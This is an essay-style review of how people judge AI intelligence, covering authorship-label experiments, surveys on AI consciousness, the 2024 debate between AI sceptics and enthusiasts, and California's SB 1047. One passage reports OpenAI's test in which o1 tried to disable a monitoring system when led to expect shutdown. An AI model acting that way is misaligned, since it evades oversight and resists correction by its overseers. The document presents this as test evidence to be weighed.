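The studies also measured people's ideas of what it means to be human, which are different from their standards for intelligence. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that love is essential to being human and that a machine without it is intelligent. A direct test would ask people what a machine must do to count as intelligent, show them a machine doing it, and ask them again. The participants also read about AI before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, and Santoro and Monin wondered whether regular users would react the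 same way.

Other experiments suggest that people do not always respond to AI by emphasising what sets humans apart. Oliver Jacobs and two colleagues questioned 133 people before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. According to pilyoung's summary of *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, participants rated their own minds more highly afterwards but considered the human mind less unique. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that machines with social and emotional abilities can lead people to judge real people, such as employees, as less human. The effect was weaker when the machines also had abilities that no human has.

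### Experiments that change only the label

Another way to look for bias is to show people the same work under different labels. If they rate it lower when they think a machine made it, the work itself can't be the reason.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how authorship labels affect judgments of writing. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings from an English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In spring 2025, 556 people and 13 language models compared the pairs and chose which version better matched the intended style. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's version.

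| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measured bias as the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. People slightly preferred the machine's writing when they didn't know who had written it, but the preference disappeared when they knew.

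The figure for people may partly reflect respect for a famous writer, because the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, and with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The bias remained, but they ran these checks only on the language models.

The result was different for an exercise with a clear rule, a ban on the letter "e", which GPT-4's version broke nine times. Only 12 of 31 people chose that version when it was correctly labeled, and 6 of 33 chose it when it was credited to Queneau. The language models, however, chose it more often when it was credited to Queneau, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 under the correct label. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people rely less on a label when they can check the work themselves.

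The models' reasons for their choices also changed with the labels. When each version of a Cockney exercise carried its true author's label, the models praised the translation's heavy phonetic spelling as a deep commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, they called the same spelling "caricatured" or nearly incomprehensible. Across 5,846 pairs of judgements, the models changed their choice in 32.5% of cases when the labels changed. Some of the changes were probably random, since the models did not always repeat their choices even under identical conditions. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from human writing and from the human preferences used in training. Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, so a grader told that the author is a machine may score the work too low.

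Experiments on art have found a similar bias. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative, as one would expect if they were protecting that belief.

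Some of the difference in how people judge human and AI work may be reasonable. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, when participants believed the artist was an AI, they reported emotion 0.35 standard deviations weaker and rated the artist's sensitivity 0.68 standard deviations lower. The lower sensitivity ratings are easier to defend, because knowing that an artist is a program is a good reason to doubt that it has feelings. Someone may also value a painting partly as a record of another person's experience, without doubting that a machine could paint it equally well.

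The 2026 studies don't all agree. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found that people were persistently biased against creative work once they learned that AI had been used, and linked this bias to concerns about authenticity. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love a piece of AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. But in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice written by AI above advice written by people, however it was labelled. Nearly a third failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have noticed the label.

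These experiments provide better evidence of bias than remarks made after a chess match, because they keep the quality of the work the same. They show that people can undervalue a machine's performance, but not that anyone changed the standard for intelligence after a machine met it.

### Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT

People also overestimate machines, as some of ELIZA's users did. According to the University of Waterloo, a survey of 300 Americans published in 2024 by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming found that two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. People who used it more were more likely to do so. Conversation with it may have persuaded them, or people inclined to see a mind in it may use it more.

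Survey results depend heavily on the question. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked the American public and AI researchers for the probability that any AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. These answers can be consistent with a survey in which people say that ChatGPT is conscious to "some degree", because someone who thinks the probability is 5% may also say that.

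People may also say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that the statement could express, from marketing to delusion. A respondent may give the answer that seems expected, show loyalty to an online community, or play along with a companion chatbot as one might with a cartoon character. People who tell a pollster that AI is stupid may likewise not believe it.

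Attributing consciousness to a system is different from overestimating its intelligence. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates experience, such as emotion, from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that a chatbot seemed conscious mainly when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and that apparent knowledge mattered less. A chatbot's style can therefore make it seem more conscious without making it more capable.

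Many people link a machine's capability to consciousness. Most members of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most of the researchers surveyed disagreed. People who make this link may conclude that a capable system must be conscious, or that a system without consciousness can't really be capable.

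### What people think happens when a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed their data. Asked what happens when someone puts a question to a chatbot, the respondents answered as follows:

- 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database.
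- 28% thought it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned.
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies.
- 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

Mishra counts the second answer as correct. It is the best of the four, though it leaves out reinforcement learning. Regular users did no better than others, with 27% choosing it. Only about half of all respondents knew that chatbots can make things up.

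Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust it too much. The same belief can also make a chatbot seem less capable than it is. Someone who thinks the answer was already stored has no reason to be impressed when a chatbot solves a new problem, and may take a wrong answer as proof that the whole system is broken. A third of respondents thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, and someone who believes that would credit the programmers with anything clever the chatbot did.

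Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 48% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but it did not test whether they knew how AI works. When asked what technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. People who rate AI as equally intelligent may therefore be thinking of very different machines.

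### What researchers count as intelligence

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in AI, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked which abilities matter for intelligence and which ones current language models lack.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
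|---|---|---|
| Generalising to new data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adapting to new tasks and environments | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Solving problems in a familiar field | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Having a body in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

Researchers in different fields largely agreed on the criteria. Only 29% considered the models of the time intelligent, and 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. Opinion differed more by career stage. About 56% of students called the existing models intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Researchers trying to build intelligent systems were more likely to think such systems already existed.

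The respondents volunteered through mailing lists and social media, so they may not represent the whole field. Their views of the models are nearly two years old, and models have since improved greatly at reasoning and at unfamiliar puzzles. Their criteria for intelligence are now more useful than their verdict on the models, because the criteria record what many researchers wanted before those improvements. If the same people now drop generalisation and reasoning from their lists, that will be better evidence of a shifting standard than any remark made after the fact. But 62% thought that no existing test measured intelligence adequately, so many could reject a high score without changing their position.

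Højer and colleagues also found a sign that opinion had shifted in the machines' favour. In a 2022 survey, language researchers were evenly split on whether text-only models could understand language. In the newer survey, only about a third listed understanding among the things models lacked. The questions and respondents differed, so the comparison is rough, but the apparent shift is the opposite of what the AI effect predicts.

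### The parallel with animal minds

Animals led people to revise their idea of human uniqueness long before computers did. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, fish for termites with grass stems and strip the leaves from twigs to make better tools. Many anthropologists had defined humans as the animal that makes tools. Louis Leakey, who had sent Goodall to Gombe, replied that scientists would now have to redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human.

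Leakey treated the failed standard honestly by admitting that the chimpanzees had met it. Toolmaking had been a poor way to distinguish humans from other animals, just as chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence. People then put more weight on other abilities, such as language. Monin told Simmons that people used to point to language, reason and logic when comparing themselves with animals. In his experiments with Santoro, these were the traits people shared with AI. News about AI led participants to emphasise traits such as morality and personality, several of which other people might attribute to a dog.

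Some claims about animals also failed for good reasons. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first thought Nim was forming sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Terrace changed his mind because he had found out how Nim produced the signs, not because he had changed his standard for language. Pfungst had similarly discovered how Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic.

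The parallel is weaker in other respects. Chimpanzees had been making tools long before Goodall saw them, so the claim that only humans made tools was false when people made it, but the claim that no computer could play good chess may have been true in 1960 and become false later. Scientists also tended to credit toolmaking animals with intelligence. When researchers reported in the 1990s that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, the crows' reputation rose, and toolmaking still counted as clever. In Højer and colleagues' survey, more researchers called ants intelligent than said the same of language models, which suggests that many of them judge animals and machines by different standards.

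Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* that people credit animals with too little consciousness and chatbots with too much, because they give too much weight to language and apparent self-reflection. People attribute feelings more readily to dogs than to pigs, despite comparable evidence. Experiments show that octopuses seek pain relief, even though they can't describe their pain. Chatbots can describe pain fluently because they learned from people's descriptions.

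This difference partly justifies using different standards. Tim Maudlin's argument from similar brains extends to chimpanzees, which share an ancestor with humans, but not to language models. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot feels what it describes, but not that it can solve a problem when someone has checked the solution.

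## How "AI is dumb" is used in public argument, 2021 to 2026

People who say in public that AI is dumb are usually arguing for something else, such as that it won't take anyone's job or that the companies selling it will collapse. American writers made most of these arguments within about a week during a quarrel in December 2024.

### Newton's two camps

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. Outsiders, who write newsletters and post on social networks, tended to believe that AI "is fake and sucks". Insiders, who build AI or study it closely, tended to believe that it is "real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them.

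As he told it, the outsiders reason that language models only predict words, so they can never become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any person. They think that making the models bigger has begun to bring smaller gains and that this slowdown is permanent. They conclude that the products will never be good enough to repay their cost, and that the industry will collapse as the market for NFTs, a type of digital collectible, had.

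Newton replied that people were already using AI for real work. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and other systems had detected tuberculosis from patients' voices and recreated the lost voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control. He also cited the roughly $250 billion technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. That is weaker evidence because, as he acknowledged, investors have misjudged whole industries before. His main complaint was that sceptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers extended what AI could do at its best.

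His chief example was Gary Marcus, who had published simple questions that defeated GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers may have trained the newer models on his exact examples, and that correcting one error is different from no longer making errors of that kind. He is right about the difference, but anyone can test whether it applies to GPT-4 by writing new questions of the same type. A critic who suspects memorisation has as much reason to do this as an enthusiast.

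### The replies

Marcus replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that Newton had misstated his view. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, though not soon and not just by making language models bigger. He also called the choice between the two camps false, because a stupid AI can be dangerous. A model that is "blind to facts" can still write propaganda, and a model that invents things could help aim a weapon.

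Marcus also agreed with Newton that governments should prepare for much more dangerous AI. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason enough to start, since a global treaty tends to take a decade. Newton had worried that scepticism lulls people into doing nothing, but it had not had that effect on Marcus.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, David Karpf of George Washington University distinguishes two ways a technology can go wrong. It may work as intended, but on such a scale that the results surprise everyone, or institutions may come to depend on it although it never worked well. His example is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that tells police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 the New York Times discussed how the system might affect privacy, on the assumption that it worked. In 2024 the paper reported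 on an audit that found it was wasting New York officers' time. By then police departments had spent millions on it, and Karpf says its errors had led them to harass innocent people.

Other critics objected to asking whether AI is real or fake. Ongweso (2024) wrote in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* that the question leaves out who pays for AI, why companies offer it and whom it harms. Paris Marx wrote in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that AI "can both suck and be dangerous".

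Newton defended his division in a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, responded that progress had been fast until 2022 and had since slowed. He pointed out that Google's Gemini 2 scored 35.1 on one benchmark where Gemini 1.5 had scored 34.3. He also admitted he had been wrong about the Winograd schemas, which machines had beaten sooner than he had imagined.

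The sceptics had the stronger argument about the two camps, since several of them clearly thought that AI was both overrated and dangerous. Newton was more accurate about the pace of progress. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) reports that AI improved much faster by almost every measure from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before. Marcus was partly right about the cause. He had told Newton that any large improvement would probably need something besides more data and computing power, and the training that produced reasoning models was such a change.

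### Nine kinds of sceptic

Benjamin Riley, an educator and a sceptic himself, thought Newton had misunderstood who the sceptics were. He sorted them into groups in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*:

| Group | Examples | Main belief |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Language models match patterns well but are weak at abstraction and new problems |
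| Neuroscientists and linguists | Tom McCoy, Ev Fedorenko | Reproducing the surface of language is not the same as understanding it |
| Critics of AI art and writing | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | Art expresses something essential about being human |
| Education sceptics | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Schools have heard such promises before, and AI tempts pupils to avoid thinking |
| Scholars of technology and power | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane | Powerful companies use AI in ways that harm people, and those harms are preventable |
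| "Neo-Luddite" commentators | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on workers |
| The "Princeton school" | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but it is not going to kill everyone |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison, Sean Trott | People should understand what the systems can and can't do |
| Gary Marcus | | Parts of several of these positions |

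Only the neo-Luddite commentators came close to Newton's description. When Riley asked him for sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, which both belong to that group. Riley's list of sceptics is one participant's impression, and he warned that it was incomplete. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Willison counted "at least nine different groups" in the list and thought Riley had described him correctly.

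The differences affect what should change a sceptic's mind. When a model learns unfamiliar games as quickly as a person, cognitive scientists who doubted that it could do so have reason to reconsider, but Chiang has no reason to change his view about novels. Anyone who treats Mitchell and Chiang as making the same argument may think the standard has shifted when neither has changed position.

### Sceptics who don't need AI to be stupid

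Some of the most durable criticism has little to do with intelligence. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term. They think people who predict human extinction help the marketing by also describing AI as enormously powerful. They would rather ask what a product automates, how it was tested, who gains from it and who it harms. They expect employers to use AI to make many jobs worse, even where it cannot do the work.

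A case from 2023 fits that expectation. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States told its helpline staff that it was closing the service, days after they had formed a union. It then had to withdraw its public chatbot, Tessa, for giving users advice on losing weight. Bender and Hanna's questions would have been just as useful if the chatbot had been excellent. Calling the whole industry a "con" is harder to defend, since many programmers now pay for AI because it does work they need done.

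In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that helps the seller. Vice later discussed the idea in connection with social media and genetics as well as AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, praised the essay. LeCun (2023) defined criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's "imagined dangers" and mirrors the hype of its advocates. In a later essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained that academics who deplore technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. That complaint no longer applies to chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of users.

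Criti-hype is a good reason to check whether a warning relies on a company's own publicity, but it can't show that the warning is false. A drug company may profit from reports that its painkiller is dangerously strong, and the painkiller may be that strong. The people who give warnings aren't the only ones with interests. Meta was also selling AI and stood to gain if governments thought it was harmless.

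The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Someone has to invent a method and turn it into products, people have to start using them, and then organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They therefore recommend making institutions more resilient instead of basing policy on the sudden arrival of superintelligence.

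Their thesis would still hold if a model could pass any examination, but it would be hard to defend if AI spread quickly through high-stakes work or if AI systems could do most of the reorganising themselves.

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026), a Bloomberg column, likewise grants that AI is extremely capable but denies that intelligence alone brings power. Los Alamos employed some of the best physicists alive but accounted for just 4% of the cost of the atomic bomb project, while factories producing uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Mukunda expects AI to advance fastest where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. Testing a cancer drug takes years, however clever its designer, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts of very rapid cures. The argument is less reassuring about harm that needs no factory, such as breaking into computers.

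### Six conclusions from one premise

LeCun concluded from his comparison of AI with a cat that AI is no danger. In 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI said that people urgently needed to learn to control AI much smarter than themselves. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. He said a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan. TechSpot reports that when the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

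The comparison is useful because it names four abilities that researchers can test separately. Models have since become much better at reasoning and planning, as their results on ARC-AGI-3 show. But even if models still lacked all four abilities, LeCun's conclusion would apply only to the danger of a machine outwitting people. The science fiction writer and activist Cory Doctorow recalled in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) that people in the 1980s feared a warning system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles and start a nuclear war. Nobody thought the system was intelligent, and a more intelligent one might have recognised the birds.

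Even the danger that LeCun had in mind may not require a cat's abilities. Newton cited OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of runs when led to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal. The testers had set up the situation to see whether this could happen, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Marcus shared many of LeCun's doubts about language models and concluded that the world should start negotiating a treaty.

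*AI cannot replace workers.* Karpf wrote that generative AI "cannot actually replace your radiologist, your lawyer", or the Environmental Protection Agency. He recalled that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. That forecast failed, which supports Karpf's claim about radiologists, but the claim needs to be tested separately for each job and retested as models improve. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, no model met the standard for employees, although two matched a contractor at one task.

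Doctorow also believes that AI can't do most of the jobs companies sell it for, but he doesn't think this makes workers safe, because a manager will dismiss people if a salesman convinces him that the software can replace them. The manager may learn otherwise only after they have gone. Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine and "reverse centaur" for a person directed by one, which can happen even if the machine isn't clever.

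The columnist Ed Zitron has argued more often than anyone that AI is a bubble. A profile excerpted by Longreads (2025) quotes him as writing, "I do not think this is a real industry." When an interviewer asked how he could be sure of a collapse, he answered, "I feel it in my soul." But whether AI is a bubble depends on revenue, costs and what investors have paid, and a technology can succeed while its investors lose everything. The internet became at least as important as people expected in 1999, but shares in many internet companies became worthless.

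Kelsey Piper, who wrote The Argument's article, thought there was a serious case that AI companies were overspending. She cited an Epoch AI analysis, which found that OpenAI earned more from GPT-5 than the model cost to run, but not enough to recover its development cost before a newer model replaced it. She thought Zitron could not use this argument because he was too committed to the claim that nothing AI companies did was profitable.

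One form of the argument is that AI only copies. *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (Clark, 2024) reports LeCun as saying that models can seem to reason when they are "merely regurgitating" what they learned in training. The law professor Neil Buchanan made a similar claim on the liberal law blog Dorf on Law, writing in *What If Intelligence Cannot Be Created Artificially (I Ask Innocently)?* (2026) that AI "simply pulls 'information' from everywhere". A friend had asked Gemini for a song about a man who moves from city to city, and the song represented Florida by heat and alligators.

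The lyrics were trite, but copying fails as a general account of what models do. The Othello and addition experiments showed why, and a more obvious reason is that OpenAI's models have solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Mathematicians had worked on this question about the equations for moving fluids since the 1930s, so there was no solution to copy. A model that can do this may still reproduce somebody's paragraph word for word, so an author can complain about copying without proving that the model can do nothing else.

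*AI should not make decisions.* Buchanan had also seen Google's AI summary report the wrong score, and the wrong winner, for a football game. If it can't collect such simple data, he asked, "can it do anything?" He repeated another commentator's comparison of AI to a calculator that gets many sums wrong without showing which ones. Such a calculator would be useless because checking a sum takes about as long as doing it, but a computer can quickly check code or a formal proof that an AI writes. A benefits office, by contrast, may not discover for months that it has wrongly refused a claim. The case for keeping AI away from a decision therefore depends on how often the AI makes errors and what happens after an error, and it can be strong even if the AI is very intelligent.

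Doctorow adds that officials may want a machine they can blame. He calls this an "accountability sink" and says that armies have used AI targeting in this way. He would prosecute whoever bombed a hospital, whether or not they had consulted a computer first. His position seems right, and it would apply even if the system never made mistakes.

*AI has no moral standing.* In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and that Google should get its consent before experimenting on it. Marcus answered in an essay, *Nonsense on Stilts*, that such systems were not "remotely intelligent" and merely matched patterns. Something has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. Philosophers usually tie this to the capacity to feel, especially to suffer. Jeremy Bentham wrote of animals in 1789 that what matters is whether they can suffer, not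 whether they can reason or talk. A mouse can feel pain even though it cannot do algebra, and a program might prove theorems without feeling anything.

A system's intelligence is therefore a poor basis for granting or denying it moral standing. Marcus's point about patterns does remove Lemoine's main reason for believing that LaMDA had feelings, though it doesn't prove that LaMDA had none. LaMDA had learned from countless people how to write about fear, so its statement that it was afraid of being switched off was weak evidence that it felt anything. A few philosophers think that having goals of one's own could be enough for moral standing, in which case some abilities, such as planning, would matter more.

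### Why people share stupid answers

Screenshots of absurd mistakes support several of these conclusions at once. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) asked why people go looking for such mistakes. In 2024 Google's search summaries advised users to glue cheese to pizza and to eat at least one small rock a day. The glue tip came from a joke on Reddit, and the rock tip came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread.

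Advait Sarkar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that those who then typed in the question already knew the answer and were hoping for a stupid one they could share as a joke. The joke also depends on imagining a user who might really eat the rock. Sarkar suggests that people partly recognise themselves in this user, and that laughing together calms their worries about being fooled or replaced. One of his examples is the line "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

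Sarkar supports this reading with posts and articles, and he did not survey anyone about their motives. Still, the reading explains why the best-known AI mistakes are a poor sample of all AI mistakes. People share an error because it is absurd, while a slightly wrong dose or date may harm someone and never spread. In June 2026 Buchanan retold a new joke in which an AI system said that only Sunday contains a fish because "day" is a type of fish, though he wondered whether somebody had set a trap.

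Sarkar wants researchers to stop presenting such answers as failures, because they take up space that evidence of real harm could fill and make the whole subject look frivolous. His advice is sound for anyone thinking of building a lecture from screenshots. But a program that cannot recognise satire has a fault, whatever the user's motive, and the same fault could mislead somebody on a subject where the error is less obvious. "Humanity's First Exam", from Google researchers, makes better use of viral mistakes by taking them as the starting point for a systematic test.

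### Old models and early declarations of AGI

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of judging models that no longer exist, and this is true of Ed Zitron. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes him saying in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models had "the same efficacy" as a year earlier. Piper found that Zitron supported his doubts about AI's usefulness with studies from 2024 and 2025 of much weaker systems. He also called Meta "kind of a dying company" in 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% that year and by another 22% in 2025. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* objects to calling him a sceptic, since a sceptic asks questions and follows the answers.

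Zitron is an extreme case. Max Read, a journalist who calls himself an AI skeptic, wrote in 2025 that the models had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he used them to transcribe recordings. He noticed that writers who attacked the skeptics rarely said whom they meant. Newton named Marcus, then partly withdrew the accusation. The forecaster Nate Silver accused "the left" of smug dismissiveness, apparently based on two tweets.

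Sceptics reply that enthusiasts also change what their terms mean, above all "AGI". Read complained that the term could refer to a godlike machine, a good new chatbot or, in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, $100 billion in profits. In 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen announced that AGI was "already here". Ross Pomeroy of RealClearScience wrote a rebuttal, which Welborn (2026) reposted on the conservative site HotAir as *Artificial Intelligence Is Still Quite 'Dumb'*. Pomeroy defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task" and said that AI's silly mistakes proved Andreessen wrong.

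Under that definition, Pomeroy needs only one ordinary mental task that AI reliably fails, and some still exist. The definition also makes his conclusion less important than it sounds, because a system could fall short of AGI by miscounting loops in a picture and still do most of an accountant's work. Andreessen's announcement is informative only if he says which definition he means and shows that AI meets it.

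Ordinary readers also accuse people of moving the goalposts. When Piper wrote that Claude was worth more to her than the $100 a month she paid for it, a commenter replied, "Golly, how the goal posts have moved!" The commenter had expected a cure for cancer, economic growth of 20% a year and an end to death. Some industry leaders have made promises on that scale, but Piper's claim was more modest, and she had not swapped it for an earlier one of her own. The commenter treated the enthusiasts as if they were one person, as Newton had treated the sceptics.

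Karpf thinks people forgive the two sides unequally. If machines replace radiologists in 20 years instead of five, he expects Hinton to get full credit and the people who doubted his date to get none. He proposes judging predictions more strictly the more power there is behind them, because a billionaire's forecast can attract investment or stop a public project. He accuses Elon Musk of promoting his tunnelling company's plans partly to discourage spending on high-speed rail. This is a good rule for choosing which forecasts to examine first, but it doesn't show which were right, and prominent people on both sides have poor records. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% were.

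## What doubt about AI has done to expectations and policy, 2023 to 2026

Governments commissioned the ALPAC and Lighthill reports and cut research in response. Recent cases are harder to interpret because most officials who doubted AI's abilities also had other reasons for their decisions, such as protecting an industry or selling chips. Doubt probably influenced a decision if the official cited it beforehand, and the evidence is stronger if the official changed course when the facts about AI's abilities changed. If the policy came before the doubt, the doubt was at most a new argument for it.

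### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

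Supporters and opponents were often talking about different models. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill because of severe risks from "the next generation of AI". On the same day Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. That was a fair description of the models of 2024, but weak evidence about later ones.

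Lofgren also had objections that did not depend on what AI could do. Nobody had yet written standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm. She also expected developers to stop releasing models for others to build on, since they could be liable for what strangers did with them.

Shortly before the veto, Newsom said he had to consider demonstrable risks versus hypothetical ones, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked for "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The latter phrase appears word for word in Lofgren's letter. Her argument may have reached him, or both may have taken the phrase from someone else.

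But Newsom did not argue that AI was too weak to be dangerous. He said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also had an economic motive, saying in a speech reported in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that any suggestion the bill lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd".

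Doubt about future abilities was therefore one documented reason among several, and nobody can tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without it. He asked experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to analyse what the most advanced models could do. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

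### The response to GPT-5

OpenAI raised expectations for GPT-5 before releasing it on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By late August he was saying that AGI was not a useful term, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 but only a little better than o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

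Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" in a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He took those narratives to predict that one model would begin to improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, several companies had models with similar scores and kept overtaking one another. This was evidence that no model had yet pulled far ahead, but it did not show that progress was slow, because companies can all improve quickly and still have similar scores. Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change".

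His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025), thought this reasonable if "imminent" meant within about a year, but not if it meant the longer periods that matter for policy. Mowshowitz saw a similar problem in a New York Times essay by Gary Marcus, who called AGI by 2027 unlikely and urged governments to rethink policies that relied on inflated expectations. Marcus's own estimate was about 8 to 15 years, which is not long for a government that has to negotiate treaties or retrain workers.

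Sacks and Krishnan were defending a policy of getting as much of the world as possible to use American chips and models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, Krishnan said an agreement with the United Arab Emirates was about "ensuring the dominance of the American AI stack". He also defended selling China the H20, an older Nvidia chip. Such sales are easier to justify if AGI is far away, because a rival gains less from the chips.

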